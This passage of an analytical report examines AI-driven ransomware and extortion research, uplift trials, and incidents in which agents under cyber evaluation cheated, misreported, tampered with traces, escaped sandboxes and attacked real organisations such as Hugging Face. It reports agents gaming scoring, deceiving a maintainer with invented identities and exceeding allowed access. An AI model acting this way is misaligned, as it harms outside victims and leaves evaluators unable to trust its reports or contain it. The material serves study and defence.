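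A refusal at this point did not stop the attack. In a case study on the server, the 120B model identified nine of the ten sensitive files, refused to read them, and then encrypted all nine. The refusals are probably weak evidence of what a determined criminal could get from an open-weight model like this one.

The smaller model had a more basic problem with encryption. Its code ran in eight of ten server runs but followed the intended encryption method correctly in only one. In most of the other seven, an attacker could have adapted the decryption program to the mistake, but some errors could leave the files unrecoverable or the encryption weak. Such errors matter commercially because the gang is selling the victim's files back. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) describes earlier strains whose faulty encryption let victims recover their files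 without paying, which left the criminals with almost no income. It also argues that an earlier strain, CryptoLocker, earned well partly because victims knew it usually returned their data. A better test of the encryption stage would try to restore the files both with and without the attacker's key.

Every run produced a note that the researchers counted as successful. They judged the notes qualitatively on whether they described the attack accurately, included details about the victim and gave clear instructions. But the note in the case study lacked personal details because the model had refused to read the files. Since that model failed to read them in most of its runs, many of its other "personalised" notes probably relied on file names and the name of the computer's owner. The perfect score shows that the models can write a suitable note, but no victims took part, so the study didn't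 test whether the notes would persuade anyone to pay.

### How much of a campaign the models ran

Raz and colleagues describe the result as a complete ransomware campaign without human involvement, and their experiments support part of this claim. Once the program had started, nobody had to choose files or write the code or the ransom note. The models adapted their choices to three different machines and often recovered from their mistakes.

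The researchers had still set the order of the tasks and limited the launch phase to three kinds of attack. They had also written a backup routine for stealing files in case the model's own code failed, so the theft scores may partly reflect that routine. As with Incalmo, the system's score reflects both the model and what people built around it.

A much larger gap is that the test leaves out many stages of an attack. The attacker starts with a foothold, an ordinary user's access and a connection to a language model. The prototype does not try to gain higher privileges, evade security software or spread to other machines, and it never negotiates with the victim or collects a payment. In the earlier table of attack stages, it covers taking data and causing harm, which cyber ranges usually simplify, and skips most of what the ranges test. Its results and those from Zero Energy do not together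 show that AI can now carry out a whole ransomware attack, because different models performed the two halves under different conditions.

The researchers also reported that the attack was hard to notice, with little disk activity and no sudden rise in computing load. This is partly because it encrypted only nine files. Encrypting so few files also disrupts a company less than encrypting a whole server, so the threat depends mostly on how much the victim wants those files back or kept private. A more general difficulty for defenders is that the model wrote different code in every run, so software that looks for known malicious code would have little to match.

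One run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers estimated would cost $0.70 on a commercial service. The average price of access to a company is more than 600 times that. The researchers suggest that open-weight models could cut the cost to zero, but this leaves out the hardware, which in their case included two data-centre graphics processors. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested far smaller models on two tasks that follow a break-in. It found that the best of them could do both, but even these models were too demanding for most malware.

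Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), from the same NYU group, came closest to a replication in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*. They ran a similar prototype with the 20B model on a machine with 288 files. In one undefended run, it completed every phase in about three minutes. In two further runs, the researchers hid invisible markers in two of the files and put a filter in front of the model. The filter recognised the markers when the prototype submitted the files for analysis, and blocked all further requests before any encryption began. Three runs provide little evidence about reliability. The defence would be more useful against attackers who rely on a commercial service, because a criminal who hosts the model privately would leave the filter out.

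### PromptLock and the ethics of building ransomware

During final testing, the NYU team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files against many antivirus programs. The security firm ESET (2025) found it there, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET also said that nobody had seen it in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work, but this caution got less attention than the discovery. After the NYU team contacted ESET, the firm updated its report on 3 September but still described PromptLock as the first known case. That description is defensible if "ransomware" includes a laboratory prototype.

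According to iTnews, the team had not clearly marked the file as academic work. A label or a message to the antivirus firms would have easily prevented the confusion. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* reported that Md Raz, the lead author, called the upload "a stroke of luck" because the belief that criminals had made the program brought wide coverage and got people discussing defences. He also said that none of the major antivirus products had detected the program. The publicity may have helped, but false alarms take up defenders' time and make the next warning easier to dismiss. Raz argued elsewhere that the mix-up showed such systems could deceive security experts. That seems too strong, since ESET had correctly guessed that the program might be a proof of concept.

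The paper states that the team released no usable ransomware. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program will not work outside a laboratory, and the team told CyberScoop that it had withheld many supporting files for fear of helping attackers. These precautions reduce the risk, but the published paper explains the design in considerable detail, and a capable criminal could learn from it without obtaining the program.

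The argument for building the prototype is that it helps defenders prepare for a threat before criminals use it. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the project as a hazard, meaning a credible source of future harm that had not caused any yet. Whether the benefit justifies the risk depends on what researchers want to learn. *OpenRansom* (Sahu, Cathis and colleagues, 2026) offers a configurable imitation of ransomware, based on 18 real families, that lets researchers record how different attacks behave on a machine. It can supply data for many detection studies without a model that invents its own attack. But it can't show whether a model can run the extortion stages, so studying that question requires something close to the NYU prototype. The team running such a study could still publish the measurements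 and share the design only with vetted researchers.

### Extortion tailored to each victim

Three months before the NYU study, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argued that the bigger change would be in how criminals make money from a break-in. Attackers have usually had to choose between putting a lot of human effort into one rich target and using the same crude attack on thousands of people. Ransomware suits the mass approach because nearly everyone wants their files back. But a particular victim might pay far more to keep one email private, and until recently finding that email meant paying a person to read through the victim's files.

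Carlini and colleagues express the attacker's calculation in a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

A language model could raise the first term by finding what each victim cares about most. It could also lower the last term by finding flaws in software too obscure to be worth a human expert's time. The researchers tried both, using models from 2024 and early 2025. Much of the material came from Enron, a US energy company whose internal emails and calls became public after it collapsed.

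| Material searched | What the models found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half a million Enron emails | More than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool found, with fewer false alarms | $60–100, against $1.50 for the conventional tool |
| The same emails, grouped by employee | An employee's affair with a colleague | Several thousand dollars |
| 680 Enron audio recordings | Three clearly incriminating conversations | Up to $15 |
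| One million random images from the web | 12 images with sensitive financial information | About $10,000 |
| 200 little-used browser extensions | 19 real flaws, three of them serious | $270 |

The affair is the most relevant result for extortion because a search for keywords or numbers would not have found it. The model had to compare one man's messages to two women and work out that he was married to one of them. In another trial, models went through 540 of an author's photos and found relatives' names and birth dates, as well as medical information on a scanned invoice. When the researchers translated a sample of emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool missed nearly all the passwords, while the language model did about as well as in English.

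These experiments show that the models could find compromising information when it was there, but not how often an ordinary victim has any. The Enron material came from a company with a great deal to hide, and because it is famous, the models may have seen parts of it in training. The web images yielded only 12 useful ones for $10,000, or more than $800 each. The researchers concluded that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable in 2025, but they expected this to change quickly, since the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

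Criminals can also tailor the size of the demand to each victim. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues worked out the economics in 2017, well before language models could read a victim's files, when individually tailored prices seemed "a long way off". Suppose three victims would pay at most $300, $600 and $1,000. If a criminal has to charge them all the same amount, the best price is $600, which two of them pay, for a total of $1,200. With a separate price for each victim, the criminal could collect up to $1,900, and the first victim becomes worth pursuing too. The same analysis shows that the most profitable single price can be one that most victims refuse, so a low payment rate does not by itself mean that the business is failing.

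A model that reads a victim's files could estimate their value, but willingness to pay also depends on backups and on whether the victim trusts the criminal. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) thought that AI would make little difference to payment rates, because payment depends mainly on the victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies, and because experienced affiliates already have extortion messages that work. This argument weakens the NYU team's claim that personalised notes would make more victims pay. It applies less to the attack described by Carlini and colleagues, which finds a different secret to threaten each victim with. Backups do not prevent a secret from being exposed, and a private person usually has no insurer or company policy to consult.

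### Which victims become worth attacking

How much automated file reading affects the choice of victims depends on the cost of gaining access. Suppose that studying each victim's files takes $300 worth of a person's time, that a model can do it for $20, and that 15% of victims pay, the rate Coveware found for cases involving only data theft. If access costs almost nothing, as it might when a criminal infects home computers in bulk, automation cuts the average payment needed to break even from $2,000 to about $130. If the criminal first has to buy access to a company for $439, the break-even payment falls only from about $4,900 to $3,100. On these assumptions, automated reading makes the most difference for attacks on individuals, while for companies access becomes the main expense.

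Automated intrusion could lower that cost as well. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI reduces the cost of each additional attack because it takes less skill and less of the attacker's time to supervise. This would put small, weakly defended organisations at greater risk, since many have been too poor to be worth an expert's attention. Criminals had already begun to use models for the extortion stages by the time of the NYU study. CyberScoop reported that one had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, in part to decide which data to steal and how to word the demands.

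Carlini and colleagues expect that many more people will need the precautions that officials, wealthy people and political dissidents already take. Keeping fewer sensitive files on their devices may protect them better than making another backup.

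## RAND's comparison of novices and agents on the same tasks

In May 2026, RAND published a trial in which AI chatbots gave people little measurable help with a set of hacking tasks. Four weeks later, it reported that AI agents had solved the same tasks with hardly any human help. The RAND studies include people working without AI, so they also provide evidence about uplift, whereas tests on simulated networks show only what an agent can do.

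### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who have AI help with similar people who don't. Researchers first assess each participant's skill, then randomly assign participants to one of the two groups and give both groups the same tasks and time limit. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. At NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But the teams had registered for one category or the other, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people who entered each category.

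The group without AI supplies the *human baseline*. Its members normally have the internet, because a real attacker would. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people and AI worked well together or people simply passed on the model's answer. If H is the score of people alone, A the score of the AI alone and HA the score of people with AI, then:

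uplift = HA / H

synergy = HA / max(H, A)

An uplift of 5 means people do five times as well with AI. Synergy above 1 means people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has given people a new capability. If nobody succeeds with or without AI, the uplift is 0/0, which is undefined.

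Keeping the groups apart is harder than in a drug trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that people in the control group can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Bonuses for good results make participants try harder, but also give them a reason to cheat. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and who described other problems, such as models that changed partway through a study. The median study had 110 participants, which is small if few of them complete the task.

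Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute uses it for help to people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next.

### The trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. Some were novices, and others were technical users, including people with some background in cybersecurity. Those with access used the models as chatbots, and the models included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini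 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for the challenges, which formed three attack chains of varying difficulty.

AI access made little clear difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

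The AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the AI taught people some basics, or encouraged them to continue, without helping equally at every later step. Safeguards also hindered some AI users. Half had a request refused, and 40% of those, about 16 people, needed at least three follow-up messages.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not significant, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, they probably finish slowly and raise the AI group's average time, so the true gain in speed could be larger.

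### What the trial could have detected

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Suppose half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, and 20% of the group without AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 38% of the group with AI. These rates are invented, but they match the 18-point difference. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about −2 to +38 points, so the data would be compatible with AI giving no help or nearly tripling the completion rate.

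If those were the true rates, a trial of this size would detect the difference less than half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, since missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Here that would take about 160 novices in each group, or twice RAND's entire sample. The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain, because it is a difference between two uncertain differences.

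The near-total failure on the harder chains is better evidence. It shows that the chatbots of 2025 were not enough to get ordinary users through a difficult attack in a day, though it can't be used to calculate an uplift ratio.

A biology trial from the same period had a similar outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. But in the UK AI Security Institute's biology study, models helped novices write workable protocols. The results probably differ because a beginner with good instructions still has to do difficult work by hand. In hacking, software can also carry out the instructions.

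### The repeat with agents

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, which lets a model run commands on the user's computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. People stepped in only to deal with frozen programs.

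| | Chatbot trial | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant, with advice | The agent |
| Human contribution | Up to eight hours of work | Simple prompts and help with frozen programs |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved all of them |

These results are compatible because the chatbot trial measured what a person achieves with advice, while the agent test measured what a model achieves with an occasional nudge. A chatbot user has to describe the problem, understand the answer, run the command and recognise from the output whether it worked, all of which Claude Code does itself. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps, even with good advice.

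The models had also improved, and RAND's comparison can't separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of letting the model run its own commands. Separating them would take two more tests, one with the 2025 models in Claude Code and another with novices using the 4.6 models as chatbots. Other evidence suggests that better models account for a good deal of the change. Sonnet 3.7 Thinking had a command line in the Incalmo study and still achieved almost nothing, and scores on Irregular's private puzzles rose steeply in the second half of 2025.

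An AI-alone condition in the original trial would have helped. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared how novices with AI, novices without AI, experts, and models working alone performed on computer-based biology tasks. With that design, researchers can see whether a model can do more than novices get it to do.

### When the agent no longer needs the person

Uplift becomes less useful as a measure once an agent can complete the task alone. Suppose an agent always succeeds, while without it a novice succeeds 0% of the time, a technical user 30% and an expert 95%. The agent adds 100 percentage points for the novice, 70 for the technical user and 5 for the expert. Any other agent that always succeeds would add the same amounts, so uplift on these tasks can't show which agent is more dangerous. Testers would have to compare speed and cost, or find harder tasks.

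An agent-only test can also replace part of the human trial. If simple prompts are enough, the agent's solve rate is a reasonable estimate of what a beginner could achieve with it, and testers can measure it in days. RAND's trial took five months, and by the time it was published, the agents that would overturn its practical conclusion were already available. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores between trials to predict the uplift from new models. These predictions would be least reliable when people start using models in a new way, as they did when they moved from chatbots to agents.

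People may still add a lot on tasks the agent can't finish. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-hour *penetration test*, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, on a simulated network. They paired 40 people, mainly by hacking experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same agent also made one attempt alone. Experts gave each weakness that a participant demonstrated one to eight points, depending on its severity.

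| | Average score | Got into the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| People with the agent | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone | 76 | 0 of 1 |

By score, the uplift is about 2.5 and the synergy 0.87, so people with the agent did slightly worse on average than the agent alone. By entry into the internal network, uplift and synergy are both about 4.3. Whether the human partner looks useful therefore depends on the measure. The agent found many weaknesses on the outer machines but didn't reach the internal network in its single attempt, which is weak evidence that it couldn't. Even with the same 65% chance as the assisted participants, it would fail about a third of the time.

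Participants in this study intervened 1,131 times, about once every eight minutes each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. The highest individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. A baseline of average participants can therefore understate what a skilled attacker can do unaided. It may also be too low because a paid volunteer has eight hours and little at stake, while a criminal can spend weeks on a profitable target.

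### Traces left by an earlier agent

During RAND's agent test, one model found and used progress another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a security finding. If a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, another attacker's agent may be able to reuse what the intruder left behind. Such an attack could be faster and cheaper than a benchmark would suggest, and investigators would have more trouble working out who did what.

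It is also a flaw in the test, because an agent that starts with another's work gets credit for steps it did not perform, and its time and cost no longer measure its own ability. The order of testing also matters, since the model tested second has an advantage. Repeated attempts are no longer independent, although confidence intervals like those calculated for the cyber ranges assume independence.

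Restoring every machine to its original state before each attempt, as DeepRed does, would fix this. Replacing the flags and passwords each time would add a check, since submitting an old flag would show that the agent had got it from an earlier attempt. Yu and colleagues gave each participant a separate copy of the network, so people couldn't benefit from one another's progress. RAND's finding probably still holds, because leftover progress can't explain how the earlier model succeeded, but the reported times and costs may be a little too favourable.

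### What a novice could do with this

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That inference is reasonable, but RAND's own researchers wrote the prompts, and RAND did not test a new group of novices using agents. A researcher knows that the challenge has a solution and can tell a frozen program from a slow one, whereas a beginner might give up or interrupt an agent that was doing well. These are small obstacles compared with learning to hack, and a better scaffold could restart frozen programs automatically.

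The choice of tasks limits the conclusion more. In a CTF some attack is sure to work, but on a company's network the agent has to decide what to attack and when to give up on a dead end. The RAND challenges also had no active defender, and Sperisen and colleagues themselves call for tests that include one. The lack of a full network matters less than it did in June 2026, because the Astra models have since taken over Zero Energy without human guidance.

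RAND goes further and considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They used to need attack programs written by someone more skilled, even for well-known flaws, but an agent can now write one on request. The claim is plausible for known flaws on neglected machines, which are close to what the challenges tested. It does not follow that a novice could run a profitable ransomware attack, because exploiting one machine is only an early step.

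## When agents break the rules of a cyber test

A flag shows that an agent has the answer, but not how the agent got it. The agent may have broken into the target as intended, or it may have found a published solution, remembered one from training or taken the answer from the software that runs the test. RAND's agents benefited from a related shortcut when one model picked up another's progress. Such shortcuts can make a score misleading and can also do harm outside the test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under evaluation had targeted real organisations.

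### How often agents cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition includes failed attempts and does not assume intent to deceive. AISI applied it to cyber tests of five models, with 475 runs per model according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. All five models tried to cheat, though no prompt told them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates from AISI's charts.

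| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Overall, agents tried to cheat in about one run in nine. If the runs were independent, chance would not easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could explain the gaps between models next to each other in the table. AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the differences depend largely on how developers trained each model. Common methods included searching the web for solutions, attacking machines other than the target and probing the test software for the answer.

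An AI monitor read the records and labelled the cheating. It may have missed some cases, so the rates are minimums. They also don't show how far cheating inflated any score, because many attempts to cheat fail. AISI staff read the records behind the institute's published capability results by hand, and to the best of their knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. That is reassuring about the results on The Last Ones, though the staff may have missed tricks they didn't recognise.

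Late in 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counted only cheating that succeeded. They found it in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs for Cybench and 4.8% of those for a benchmark on known software flaws, where agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models about runs in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, and may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. The reasoning that models write as they work was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. Sometimes a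 model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it anyway.

### Tracing where a flag came from

Testers therefore have to look at what the agent did. The full record of a run, called a *trace*, contains the agent's commands, their output and usually its reasoning. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) used traces to study where each flag came from, or its *provenance*. They ran six models on 240 CTF challenges from four public benchmarks, including Cybench, for a total of 1,435 attempts.

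The method puts the steps of a run in order, then looks for the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag first appears in the target's output after that attack, the method counts it as the product of an executed attack. If the flag first appears in the model's reasoning, a person decides whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed. Two AI judges from different developers labelled every run.

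| Source of the 1,056 recovered flags | Share |
|---|---|
| An attack visible in the trace | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, as confirmed by a person | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The unsupported 16.2% comes to 171 flags, but few of them involved cheating. In 151 cases, a fault in the challenge left the flag where the agent could read it. Another 17 flags came from memory or an outside source. In one of those cases, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent could not reach its target and found the organisers' published solution instead. A DeepSeek agent in a similar position said the challenge was well known and produced the flag without running anything.

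Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6, apparently in percentage points, since only that reading fits the study's other figures. This standard is too strict for some purposes because it excludes the 115 flags that a model worked out by reasoning, which can be the skill a cryptography puzzle is meant to test. Removing only the unsupported flags would lower the overall score by about 12 points.

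The correction also changed the ranking of the models, mainly because the share of unsupported flags differs between benchmarks. It ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench, so a single discount for all CTF scores would be wrong. A quick automated check of only the command that first produced the flag marked 28% of the executed attacks and 29% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, so it could hardly tell them apart.

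Security researchers rechecked 92 runs without seeing the original labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the labels for real attacks, but only 86.7% of the labels for flags that came from the target with no attack shown. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that a sizeable group is unsupported.

Testers can also rerun the agent's finished attack against a fresh copy of the target with a new flag. An attack that relies on a remembered or copied flag will fail this check. However, the check will not catch an agent that used a weakness the builders left in the target by accident, because the same shortcut will work again.

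### What a discarded run can hide

Marking every irregular run as a failure can understate an agent's ability, because the shortcut itself may show skill. The clearest example is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 898 real software flaws. The agent receives one flaw and must turn it into a working attack that captures a flag. An AI judge then reads the trace and rejects the result if the agent captured the flag through a different flaw.

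| Model | Flags captured | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% in counted successes but by only 8% in flags captured. In 90 of its runs, GPT-5.5 broke into the software by a route the benchmark didn't credit, often through a more useful flaw near the one it was given. Wang and colleagues had good reason to exclude those runs, since they wanted to know how dangerous particular flaws were. They also treated the excluded runs as an important sign of capability, and a ransomware gang could use any flaw that let it in.

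METR (2026) had the same difficulty with software tasks. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, here the length of task the model completes half the time, and found that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
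| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting the rule-breaking runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. When there is time, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again.

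Some shortcuts reveal more about an agent's abilities than others. Finding a published answer is little evidence that the agent could attack a new target. Exploiting an unintended flaw in the target software demonstrates much the same ability as the intended attack. Breaking into the software that runs the test can demonstrate a more serious ability than the one the test was designed to measure. A solve rate alone omits these differences, so it makes sense for testers to publish both the score under the rules and what agents achieved outside them.

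The rules can be too strict. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an old prompt that forbade agents to look up any information about a flaw. Human researchers would normally download the software's source code and study it, so the rule could have made models look weaker than they were. CAISI now lets agents do this but still forbids published attacks.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

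From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one. It intended agents to attack only the simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

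AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure full capability. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet. The software developer Willison (2026) found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The set-up did make an attack on outsiders possible, but it doesn't fully explain why an agent created false identities and used them for hours when nobody had told it to deceive people.

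Some prompts also contained errors that made the range appear impossible to solve within the rules. These errors probably contributed to the rule-breaking, although agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not determine how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35, but these counts are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent.

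AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. By then the activity had gone on for three days, because nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block an action, and finer controls on network traffic. Testers will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and AISI will check that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is also searching older evaluations for similar behaviour. When AISI ran Zero Energy in November, the agents had no internet access, though a router error let them skip the outer barrier.

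### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger incident happened earlier that month. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. OpenAI's technical report says they got out through an unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied their software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

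METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

The agents that started this had mostly received impossible tasks. ExploitGym is built from real flaws, and nobody knows in advance whether each one can be turned into an attack. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flags without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they got the flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not switched on the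 judge's check, so the agents could have just submitted their flags.

Early press coverage and OpenAI's own report give more weight than METR does to the idea that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks. METR's account of the motive is probably better. It draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 traces with their reasoning, and many agents already believed that their tasks had no answer to steal. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and could not query the main model involved.

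Some agents also tampered with their traces. In about 7% of the traces, the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. The cases METR found were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering. Provenance analysis depends on accurate traces, so testers need to record commands and network traffic somewhere the agent cannot reach.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving one another notes through the same package service since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. A security alert on 27 June was traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. It detected the later activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

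### Containing a test

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Developers now run so many tests that even failures this rare will happen.

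The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the test environment, had left the machines connected. One fictional company shared its name with a real domain, and Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs. OpenAI reported a similar accident with one of its models at Irregular. Anthropic regards its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. That is fair where the model had no reason to doubt the prompt, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and did not stop. A newer research model did stop when it reached that conclusion, though this happened in only one run.

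The most direct protection is a network from which the agent cannot reach any real system, with live monitoring in case the barrier fails. Cutting off all access makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker can download tools and read documentation. For cyber tests, CAISI compromises by allowing package installation and access to a short list of approved sites. But the package service was the way out in the Hugging Face break-in, so testers need to treat every service an agent can use as a possible target.

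Testers also need to deal with unsolvable tasks. AISI's July analysis describes another one, created by accident, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems. These cases suggest that impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, but the cases came to light only because something had gone wrong. Testers could measure the effect by giving the same agents solvable and unsolvable versions of a task on a sealed network. If an agent produced a flag from an unsolvable version, testers would also know it had taken a shortcut.

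For most tasks, a person or a script can confirm beforehand that the intended route works. Many of the flaws in ExploitGym have no known solution, however, so an agent needs a permitted way to report that a task is impossible. Giving credit for such reports could encourage agents to give up early. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved only seven and 12 of the 898 tasks respectively, often stopped after judging a flaw unusable.

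## How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical for cyber risk

OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in when tests of its next model, Astra, raised a different concern. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra Critical for cyber risk, the first of its models to get that rating, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. The published evidence supports the rating reasonably well, but the rating also depended on how OpenAI interpreted a loosely worded threshold.

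### What High and Critical mean

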